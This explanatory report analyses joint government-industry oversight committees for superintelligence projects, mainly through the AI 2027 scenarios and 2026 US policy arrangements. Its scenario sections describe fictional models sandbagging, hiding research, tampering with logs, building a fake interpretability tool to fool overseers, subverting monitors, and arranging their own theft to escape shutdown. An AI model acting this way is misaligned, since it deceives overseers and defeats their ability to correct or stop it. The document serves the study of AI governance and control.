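# Joint Government and Developer Oversight Committees for Superintelligence Projects

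## What a joint oversight committee is and when one would be formed

A joint oversight committee is a body in which government officials and the leaders of an AI company both vote on how the company's AI project proceeds. The idea comes up in discussions of what a state should do when a private company seems close to building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The best-known example is fictional and comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, in which the White House sets up an "Oversight Committee" over the leading American AI company.

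A government would form such a committee in a fairly specific situation. A developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) has handed most of its research to its own AI systems. It uses the strongest of them only internally and offers customers a weaker one. Some of the staff who test the strongest system suspect that it has unintended goals, but their evidence is circumstantial. A foreign rival is a few months behind. Officials hear of the suspicion late, possibly from a newspaper. They want a say in what happens next, but they cannot run the project without the people who built it.

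### How the situation could arise

AI systems that do AI research help build better AI systems, which then do the research faster. If this loop is strong enough, progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion. AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, measures the speedup with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, a developer makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as it would in ten months without AI help. The multiplier grows far more slowly than the AI workforce, because experiments also need computing power and each extra coder adds less than the last. In the scenario, AI labour equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up thirtyfold, makes a developer's algorithmic progress only four times faster.

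Developers have begun moving toward what Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. "We are not there yet," the company adds. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led about 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. A model "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. A Chinese report on the same release, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), says the figure was under 1% in February and notes that Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Claude models also graded the work, so the 26% figure depends on the judgement of the systems being measured.

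There is also some outside evidence from a small team at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and very tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. This is a real speed-up at one company, but it is far below tenfold and is not quite the same measure as the scenario's multiplier.

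Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) explain that it carries its own risks because companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let them read private code, execute programs on company servers or launch training runs. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer a wider definition that covers any model doing privileged work inside the company, such as research, safety testing or upkeep of core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. The definitions used can determine which models outside evaluators see. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the developer has promised to show British evaluators its models before deployment, but it defines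 deployment as external release, so it doesn't have to show them its strongest model while that model is used only in-house.

Governments also learn late about models that companies keep internal. These models don't generate the user reports, outside research and press coverage that released ones do, so officials know only what the company chooses to tell them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early primer on the subject, found no governance of internal deployment. California has since passed a law, SB 53, that requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries, and New York has a similar act. But as Kwon and Casper point out, regulators receive the summaries without the underlying test data, and neither law gives them an independent way to verify what they read. Quarterly reporting is also slow, since if algorithmic progress ran at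 10 times its ordinary rate, each quarter would contain two and a half years of ordinary progress.

Inviting outside evaluators in helps, but only to a limited extent. METR had unusually close access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. An official who read the published version would learn the conclusions but have to take much of the support for them on trust.

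### Misalignment and the Spec

A model is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developer intended it to have. The developer sets out the goals, rules and chain of command that the model should follow in a document that Kokotajlo and colleagues call the Spec, short for model specification. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitution as examples of such documents.

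Training a model on a Spec does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Training rewards behaviour that looks right to the grader, so an honest answer and one that only seems honest earn the same score if the grader cannot tell them apart. After training, the developer can observe the model's behaviour and report that it appears to follow the Spec so far, but cannot confirm this by inspecting the model's internals. The staff in the situation above therefore suspect a problem but cannot prove it, and somebody has to decide what to do based on evidence that competent people interpret differently.

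The Spec raises a second problem, which gets worse if training works. Every copy of a model that has absorbed its Spec will follow it, both in the research department and wherever else the company or the state uses the model. Suppose a new clause ranked one executive's instructions above everyone else's. Human staff given such a rule would argue, leak it and in some cases refuse, but several hundred thousand copies of the model would start obeying that executive overnight. The models also help to train their successors, so the clause could carry forward into later systems. The right to amend the Spec is therefore about as important as the right to switch the model off, and a committee with only the power to switch it off would leave much of the control over the project where it was.

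### Four questions that define the committee

A joint committee becomes an attractive alternative to government orders or a takeover when the government and the developer can't do without each other. The developer has the staff, the working knowledge and usually the computers, while the government has legal powers, contracts and a kind of protection that no company can buy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A committee is also attractive because the two sides can agree on one faster than a legislature can pass a law.

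An agreement between a government and a developer to form a joint oversight committee can mean different things, depending on who votes, what the votes bind, where the committee's authority comes from, and whom its members answer to.

In a joint oversight committee, government officials and developer leaders both vote. A seat without a vote is not enough, because an observer has no say in decisions. The same is true of visiting experts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed independent evaluators who would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. This would give the government much of the information it lacks, but no share in decisions.

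The committee holds binding votes on whether a model stays in internal use, whether a training run starts, what the model may do without human approval, and what goes into the Spec. Its authority can be narrower, but a committee that voted only on public release would have no say over a suspect model that the developer never planned to release.

A joint committee's authority might come from a statute, a contract, a presidential order or the company's own charter. The committee in *AI 2027* is based on an existing contract between the developer and the government, which the two sides amend. The source of authority affects how hard the arrangement is to undo. Ending a committee created by statute takes another act of the legislature, while the parties to a contract can renegotiate it in private.

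A joint committee is unusual because its members answer to different authorities. The officials answer to the president or an agency head, who can dismiss them, and less directly to the legislature and the voters. The executives answer to their company's board and shareholders. Only a court, or the legislature by passing a new law, can hold the whole committee to account, and after a bad decision each half can blame the other.

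These answers set the joint committee apart from more familiar bodies. At an independent regulator, only the commissioners vote, and they rule on what companies propose to do, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors. An advisory board may seat executives beside officials, but whoever receives its advice can ignore it. An all-government task force can coordinate agencies and test models, but the developer has no vote. A company board binds the company, but its directors owe their duties to the company, not the public. Under outright public ownership, the state makes the decisions itself. Hastings-Woodhouse outlines a government project of this kind, in which a board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, would approve or block each new training run.

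### Oversight and joint management

The word "oversight" in the committee's name is misleading. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the body an Oversight Committee but, in the same sentence, describe it as "a joint management committee". The description is more accurate because the members would make decisions together rather than check decisions made by someone else. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. A regulator that licenses a power station has endorsed it and would be embarrassed if the design turned out to be bad. But the regulator did not choose the design, and it gains nothing if the station opens before a competitor's.

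An invented case shows what goes wrong when one body does both jobs. A committee of five executives and four officials governs a developer whose strongest model does most of the research. In March the safety staff report that the model has deleted records of failed tests on three occasions, and they ask the committee to suspend it. The executives reply that the deletions could be a fault in a clean-up routine, and that the company would lose its lead if the model were suspended. The committee votes 6–3, with four executives and two officials in the majority, to keep the model running under a new monitoring system. In May the staff report that the model has deleted a fourth record, which the monitoring system did not detect and an engineer found by chance.

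Formally, the committee faces the same question as in March, whether to suspend the model. But to decide what the fourth deletion means, the members must also decide whether the monitor they ordered was ever good enough, and six of the nine are already on record about that. The two officials among the six have assured their superiors that the monitor would work. Voting to suspend now would mean admitting that the company, with the government's consent, ran a model for two months that it should have stopped. Members can avoid that admission by voting to continue, blaming the monitor, and ordering a better one.

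This problem can arise even if all six are honest and none of the officials are under the company's influence. It therefore differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulators towards its own interests. It can even arise when no companies are involved, as it did at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both ran and regulated American atomic energy until the mid-1970s. In the invented case, the committee also writes the report that goes to the president and Congress, so the people who might catch the mistake have to rely on the committee's own account of it.

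Suppose instead the company's managers had made the March decision alone, and an inspector with the power to suspend the model had reviewed it in May. The inspector might still have been wrong, but would have lost nothing by admitting that the monitor had failed.

But the inspector would probably know less and learn it later. The officials on the committee heard about the first three deletions at a meeting in March. An outside regulator in California would have received a report within fifteen days if the deletions met the law's definition of an incident. Otherwise, it might have received a line in a quarterly summary. At a multiplier of 10, the project does five months' work in fifteen days. This is the strongest argument for putting officials on the committee.

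Committee members need not review their own votes. Hastings-Woodhouse separates decision-making from review even in a government-owned project. The board approves or blocks the main decisions, an internal audit team examines how the project handles risk, and a monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. A joint committee could likewise have each of its decisions reviewed by people who had no vote on it. Those reviewers would still get most of their evidence from the developer's staff and, as models take over the research, from the models themselves.

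## The Oversight Committee in the AI 2027 scenario

The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* governs OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads AI development. *AI 2027* invents OpenBrain and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, to avoid singling out real firms. By September 2027, OpenBrain is using Agent-4, a model that does AI research better than any human. The committee's first decision is whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has a different ending for each choice.

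### From contract to committee

The government becomes involved gradually. In February 2027 OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute. A staffer writes the President a memo with options up to full nationalisation, but his advisers, who are tech industry leaders, argue against nationalisation. He only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department. Chinese spies then steal the model, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. By May the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models. Some employees who sympathise with AI safety are then fired for fear that they might become whistleblowers.

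In August officials draw up emergency plans. They could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to give OpenBrain other companies' data centres. They also ask the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres, and agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system. Of these steps, only the shutdown system gives the government a say in whether OpenBrain should keep using a particular model.

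OpenBrain then develops Agent-4, running 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed and making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity. Agent-3, the previous model, tests Agent-4 and finds that adding random noise to copies of it improves their performance on some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been underperforming on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover in copies working on unrelated tasks. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and *AI 2027* describes the evidence as inconclusive.

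The safety team circulates a memo and asks the company to freeze Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent system. The company's leaders are interested, but DeepCent is two months behind and they don't want to pause alone.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress sends subpoenas to officials, executives and safety researchers. Foreign allies realise that they have seen only glimpses of obsolete models, and European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI. White House officials worry that Agent-4 may be misaligned, that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, and that the company's aims may diverge from the country's. They are also concerned about voters who fear for their jobs.

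The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense employee protests. Instead, it expands the contract to create the Oversight Committee, on which several government employees sit with the company's leaders. Before the committee has decided anything, the administration commits itself to the arrangement by telling the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established the needed oversight.

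### The first vote

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the entire project depends on a model that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is just two months behind. They say a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably by military force, or negotiate a last-minute treaty, and both options seem extreme and unlikely.

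The two sides are arguing about different things, one about how bad it would be if Agent-4 were misaligned and the other about how weak the evidence of misalignment is. A member who thought misalignment only 20% likely could reasonably vote to stop, given the stakes, while one who thought it 60% likely might still vote to continue if a Chinese lead seemed just as disastrous. But voting to continue for that reason assumes that China could control what it built. In the scenario it can't, because DeepCent's model is also misaligned.

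OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise that would understandably appeal to undecided members. Agent-4 would get more safety training and more sophisticated monitoring, and the company would continue at almost full speed. But the models that monitor Agent-4 are less capable than it is, and if it is already hiding its goals, more training could make it better at hiding them.

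The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so only two members would need to change sides to reverse the result. The scenario does not break down the votes by officials and executives. Both groups would lose a good deal of power if the project slowed down.

### If the committee votes to race

In the race ending, six members vote to continue internal use of Agent-4. OpenBrain modifies the Spec and does a little retraining with a new technique, which removes the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 becomes more cautious and continues its main task of designing its successor, Agent-5. It gives Agent-5 one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. The company ignores the safety team's memos, as it already does many others.

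In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November, and from then on the committee bases its decisions on evidence that Agent-5 has arranged. The model has access to the company's messages and email, and can predict what would make the members halt the project and what would make them trust it more. Its most effective trick is a fake interpretability tool, which is supposed to reveal what a model is thinking. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are benign, and people who suspect a trick sound like conspiracy theorists.

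The Committee's members decided in the October vote that things are probably fine. Nothing bad has happened since, and China is still only a few months behind. The members are jubilant at what Agent-5 can do, and OpenBrain gives it more autonomy in industry, lobbying and defence research. China, now desperate for a slowdown, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that the country shouldn't stop when it is winning, and he agrees.

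By mid-2028 Agent-5 is advising most senior officials. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and it has completely subverted the system that monitors it. In 2029 the American and Chinese models propose a peace agreement under which both countries will replace their models with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 secretly serves the two misaligned models, and in mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone.

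The committee fails because it stops receiving true information, although no one abolishes it or takes away its powers. AI 2027 argues that the story would still work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because it is telling powerful people something they already believe.

### If the committee votes to slow down

In the other ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead the committee to vote 6–4 to slow down and reassess, which is less than the researchers asked for. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running but locks the memory bank that its copies share. Half a million copies that used to exchange information directly must now write to each other in English, and weaker models can read every message. Agent-4 has told many lies that it now has to keep consistent, and the safety team collects them to train a lie detector.

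OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, quintupling its alignment expertise. They take frozen versions of Agent-4 from successive weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its earlier research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other. The researchers work out that Agent-4 had mostly solved interpretability and was hiding the results so it could use them to align the next model to itself. OpenBrain finally shuts Agent-4 down.

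The proof that Agent-4 was misaligned therefore came after the committee voted to lock the memory bank, and as a result of that vote. In October, the sceptics were right that nobody had shown Agent-4 to be misaligned, but the committee did not have to settle that question before voting for a measure that would help answer it. The lock was also reversible, whereas letting Agent-4 design its successor would have been very hard to reverse.

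Safer-1, which replaces Agent-4, reasons in English that the staff can read. It is also misaligned, but any plotting would show up in its written reasoning. OpenBrain still loses its lead by slowing down. Safer-1 makes research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up. To compensate, the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The heads of the other companies cooperate on condition that they get a place in the project.

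### The enlarged committee

By November 2027, OpenBrain's new leadership includes several rival chief executives and some officials, with the President over them. They are starting to realise how much power they have. Their AI will follow human orders, but the Spec is vague about whose orders, and seems to put the company's leaders at the top. A few of them fantasise about taking over the world. A small group could, for example, train secret loyalties into the models, which would still appear to obey everyone else. Nobody tries it, some because they have scruples and others because they fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. A secret loyalty would also be harder to conceal in models that reason in English.

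The enlarged Oversight Committee formalises the balance between industry and government. Its members are five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and the companies it absorbed, and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must sign off on any change to the Spec, although the scenario does not specify whether the vote must be unanimous. The Spec requires the models to give priority to orders the committee has formally approved, then to orders from individual project leaders, then to orders from anyone else on the project. It also bars them from helping with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.

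The other safeguard is that every member can read the logs of all interactions with the models, as can the members' staff and AI assistants. If a member asked a model for help in outmanoeuvring a colleague, the colleague could find out. Consumer conversations are exempt to protect privacy, but consumers don't have access to the most powerful models.

These rules protect the members from each other but do much less for people outside the committee, who can't see the logs and have no say over the Spec. If the members all wanted the same improper thing, being able to read each other's logs would not stop them.

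The scenario also leaves unclear how far the committee can bind the President. In February 2028 Safer-3, which by then is better than top human experts at almost every cognitive task, sets out the main options for dealing with China: hold back and let China overtake the United States, race for a decisive advantage, or make a deal. The President consults his advisers and the committee, then decides to race. The committee seems only to advise him on this decision.

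### The 2028 election

The Vice President is running for president, and Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Committee members don't all support the same candidate, and none of them can get campaign advice in secret because the logs are open.

In March, the committee members argue about what help the AI may give political campaigns. Some think a sitting government should be able to ask it which policies people want, since this benefits the public as well as the government's chances of reelection. Others reply that the same is true of any candidate. They settle on equal access for both major parties. Some members support this on principle, but there is also an implicit threat that someone will blow the whistle, and members expect that Congress, the courts and the public would not tolerate a committee that picked the next president.

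The members are less successful with larger questions. They discuss whether they could rewrite the Spec to balance everyone's interests, whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, and whether there should be safeguards against the committee itself, but they mostly try to avoid answering. Meanwhile, the project reaches superintelligence in April with Safer-4. AIs produced most of its safety case, the documented argument that it is safe. In May the public gets a smaller version, without being told that it has instructions to improve public sentiment about AI.

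In July, Safer-4 and DeepCent's model negotiate a treaty that ends the arms build-up, and privately agree on how to divide the resources of space. Safer-4 reports both agreements accurately to the White House, but the public hears only about the peace treaty. The Vice President, who had been trailing badly in the polls, moves five points ahead.

By September the committee contains the President and several of his allies but few supporters of the opposition candidate. Enough members still vote to give both campaigns mostly equal help from the superintelligence, such as writing speeches. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President mentions a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent says Congress should be in control, not an unelected committee. The Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow. Most of the public accepts this, and he wins easily.

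The election is fair in the sense that neither candidate has a better AI. But voters don't know exactly who is on the committee, or that the AI they talk to has instructions to make them feel better about AI. Equal access also depends on the committee behaving well, and one side has far more friends on it than the other.

### Why the position cannot last

After the election the country prospers, and by 2030 most of the world has joined a government under obvious American control. The committee still controls the AIs. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that it can't hold the hard power indefinitely while leaving democratic politics mostly alone. Cheap AI would let people investigate who really runs their country, and once they understood, they would demand that power return to democratic institutions. The committee would have to surrender it or use the AIs to subvert democracy.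 It could delay the choice by giving the public only AIs that conceal the truth, which Kokotajlo and colleagues also count as subverting democracy.

AI 2027 describes both outcomes as plausible. A member who wanted power to be widely shared could go to the press or to Congress. Congress could do little if the committee were united, because all the AIs would obey it. But if the committee were split, no faction could use the AIs alone, and Congress would regain real influence. Control might then pass to Congress and eventually to the public.

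On the other side are members who are ambitious, or who broke the law on their way up and fear what a superintelligent investigator might find. They could purge colleagues who objected or win them over with small concessions. The AI might even offer them a non-violent plan that was very unlikely to fail. AI 2027 suggests that the members would probably have foreseen this and fought it out in 2028, before outsiders knew there was anything to fight over.

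In this ending, disagreement among perhaps fifteen people is the public's main protection. It is fairly weak protection, because the committee's rules don't require any members from the opposition, the courts or Congress.

### A forecast, not a recommendation

*AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy and repeatedly denies that it is recommending any of the events it describes. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The race ending was written first because it seemed most plausible. The slowdown ending returns to the same branching point and follows what seemed the most likely way for humans to stay in control. *AI 2027* favors slowing down over racing but doesn't endorse many of the other choices in either ending. It considers the slowdown ending technically optimistic about alignment, and that ending also requires luck and virtuous people winning the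 power struggles.

The best guess in AI 2027 was that a committee like this would vote to continue. This is informed opinion about how such people behave, and the tabletop exercises give it some support, but a written scenario can't show how often a real committee would vote that way.

When they published the scenario, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that produced the scenario, said that an intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027 after all.

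### Would Agent-4 have let them do it?

The slowdown ending has an obvious problem. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and is good at predicting what its developers will do, so it ought to know that they have caught it. It also ought to notice the preparations for locking its memory bank, which would take planning, coding and testing. It could plant a backdoor in the company's network, let a competitor steal a copy of it, or leak damaging facts about the people who want to shut it down, but in the story it does none of these things.

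AI 2027 considers this but keeps the plot. It suggests that Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but less good at office politics, and that trying to escape would be very risky for it. The committee might also decide out of Agent-4's sight and act before the model could react. Agent-4 talking its way out of trouble is more or less what happens in the race ending, so that possibility could be a reason to think the slowdown ending less likely.

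In a later comment on the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Kokotajlo also admits that it is a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", and says that it would probably find some way to resist. A 6–4 vote to slow down is much less useful if the suspected model guards the network the members use to discuss it. A real committee would need its own secure communications, and a way to cut the model off that the model did not help build, before it had any reason to use them.

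### A scenario with several developers

That second scenario, which Steven Veld wrote and published in January 2026, changes two of the original assumptions. Agent-4 fights back, and OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it. Competition pushes the companies to release their models sooner. NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check from hospital software to make it faster, and four intensive-care patients die. The deaths alarm the public and Congress, which requires companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for national security testing.

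When the Agent-4 memo leaks in October, the government has another advanced model, Elaris's Elara-3, to compare with Agent-4. The President orders the two models to evaluate each other under the department's supervision. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House decides that it can't keep running a model that is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4.

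No joint committee exists at this stage. The government bases its decision on a test it supervised and a standard of proof it set for itself, and OpenBrain has no vote. This is possible because OpenBrain has competitors, so the country can shut down one company's best model and still have another. In the original story, OpenBrain is so far ahead that stopping its model means stopping the American project.

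The committee forms only in November, after the President has used the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. Government employees and company leaders sit on it and make all decisions important to national security. The United States later offers seats with limited votes to its closest allies: the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, as well as Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Israel. They can vote on matters such as whether to develop something that would give the United States a decisive military advantage. A joint committee could apparently add members this way without letting them vote on daily business.

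But by the time the committee meets, it can no longer control Agent-4. Before the shutdown, the model had let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, which spreads from China to computers around the world. The copy gains influence over several governments and their weapons, and it and its Chinese ally eventually negotiate for three-quarters of the resources of space. A committee's orders bind a developer's staff and computers but have no effect on a copy running elsewhere.

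Veld's version has its own optimistic assumptions. According to the scenario's commentary, having more developers raises the chance that one of them succeeds at alignment, but it also raises the chance that one produces a dangerous model and gives each more reason to cut corners. Veld is also more hopeful about alignment than the rest of the group. Kokotajlo thinks the events move a bit too fast and end a bit too well, although similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

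### The 2026 proposal

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, which it presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* describes it as a "verified slowdown", with power spread over more companies and countries. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about everything except the model weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

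Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor who also co-wrote the first scenario, explains how this would work. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones through sales records and visible data centres, expecting to find about 98.5% of them. All these chips would go into data centres that the other side could audit. Existing companies would keep training models there, under a capability limit that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at the level of the best human experts and spend years using those models to work on alignment. The group estimates that a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the plan has a time limit.

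Plan A would remove much of the appeal of a joint committee. The Oversight Committee exists because a single company has a secret lead, a rival is two months behind, and officials can learn what is going on only by joining the company's leaders. Under Plan A, the rival has accepted the same limit, outsiders can inspect the research, and several companies are working at a similar level. Executives would still run their companies, but they would not vote on how fast everyone goes. However, Plan A needs an agreement between two governments that don't trust each other, whereas OpenBrain's committee needed only a contract amendment.

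It is less clear who would make decisions under the agreement. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal has no actual decision procedures. Somebody would have to judge whether the latest models were safe enough to justify raising the limit, and most of the people qualified to judge would work for the companies that wanted it raised. If the governments gave those people votes, they would create another joint committee, though this one would include two governments, and outsiders could check its evidence.

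## Government and industry AI bodies in the United States compared with a joint committee

As of December 2026, no American body lets government officials and AI executives vote together on how a developer runs its project. Several arrangements have some features of a joint committee. Executives have sat beside officials on an advisory board and signed a safety accord with the President. Officials have arranged to test models before release, and in the summer of 2026 they made two developers hold models back. Each arrangement falls short on at least one of the four questions that define a joint committee: who votes, what the votes bind, where the authority comes from, and whom the members answer to.

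### An advisory board with chief executives on it

Of the U.S. bodies, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board came closest to a joint committee in membership. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2024 under an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. The Secretary of Homeland Security chaired the board, and its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the governor of Maryland, the White House science adviser, academics and leaders of civil-rights groups.

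But the board could only advise the Secretary on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. This remit did not cover the developers' own research, so the board could discuss how an electricity company should use a model, but not whether OpenAI should start a training run. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that suggested responsibilities for developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators.

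The board lasted less than a year. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land, and Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees the same week. This did little damage because no developer had been waiting for the board's permission. If a joint committee rested on the same kind of order, a new president could end it just as quickly, and the executives might then be in sole charge of the project.

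### The accord of 29 September 2026

Executives and the President met again in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. Anthropic had reported four such cases, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The idea for an accord came from the industry. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner and then circulated a draft. Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it, and administration officials helped shape the text before the executives met Trump for lunch. Trump signed it with Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg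 Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. Both companies build their own models, and some signatories depend on their data centres.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the terms in detail. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment. The monitoring covers the models' alignment and their capabilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical threats, and the company must also make sure that its models don't break into systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors on the company's board receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company fixes what they find. The six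 companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve.

Including training is useful because it brings in models that a developer never releases. A company that signed the accord could not use OpenBrain's narrow definition of deployment to avoid monitoring a model in training, though it might still try the same argument for a finished model used only in-house.

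However, the reports go no higher than the company's own board. The terms don't require anyone to send them to the government, and each company finds its own auditor. If staff suspected that a model was hiding its goals, officials would learn of it only if the company chose to tell them or somebody leaked it.

On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Directors on the board committee, hearing directly from safety staff, might have acted on those warnings. But because directors owe their duties to the company, they would have weighed the warnings against the cost of a delay to it, and no one on the committee would have represented the public.

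The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Stan points out that it has no penalties or timeline, and Trump described it only as "morally binding". The signatories accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but did not commit to supporting any law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

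Outside experts disagreed about how much such a promise is worth. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord tries to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Among those involved, Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

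A public promise has some force, since a company caught breaking it would embarrass itself and a president who had also signed it. A company would probably keep a promise to hire auditors, which costs a large developer very little. It is much less likely to keep a promise to suspend its best model while a rival is two months behind, and people have proposed a joint committee to handle that decision.

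### The board that Trump described

On the day of the signing, Trump also suggested something closer to a joint committee, a group of about ten people who would "watch over the whole enterprise". He said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the accord. He did not say who the ten might be, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The fictional Oversight Committee casts ten votes too, but the two have little else in common so far. Trump did not say whether executives would have seats or whether the group could order a company to do anything.

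The companies could also form a committee of their own. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), predicts that the government will give the six signatories implicit approval to set up a self-regulatory organisation. Firms in an industry use such a body to write and apply their own rules. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. Jay Clayton, now the Director of National Intelligence, oversaw it when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

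The financial body has thousands of member firms and an independent board that includes directors who represent the public interest, so a few firms would find it hard to take over. Six AI companies would lack these protections. Nguyen argues that no one will trust the six companies if they alone define safety and judge their own compliance. He would add other members, such as banks and hospitals that use advanced models, government laboratories and public-interest groups. These new members would advise on standards. If the companies rejected their advice, the new members could say so publicly or take the matter to a government-appointed overseer.

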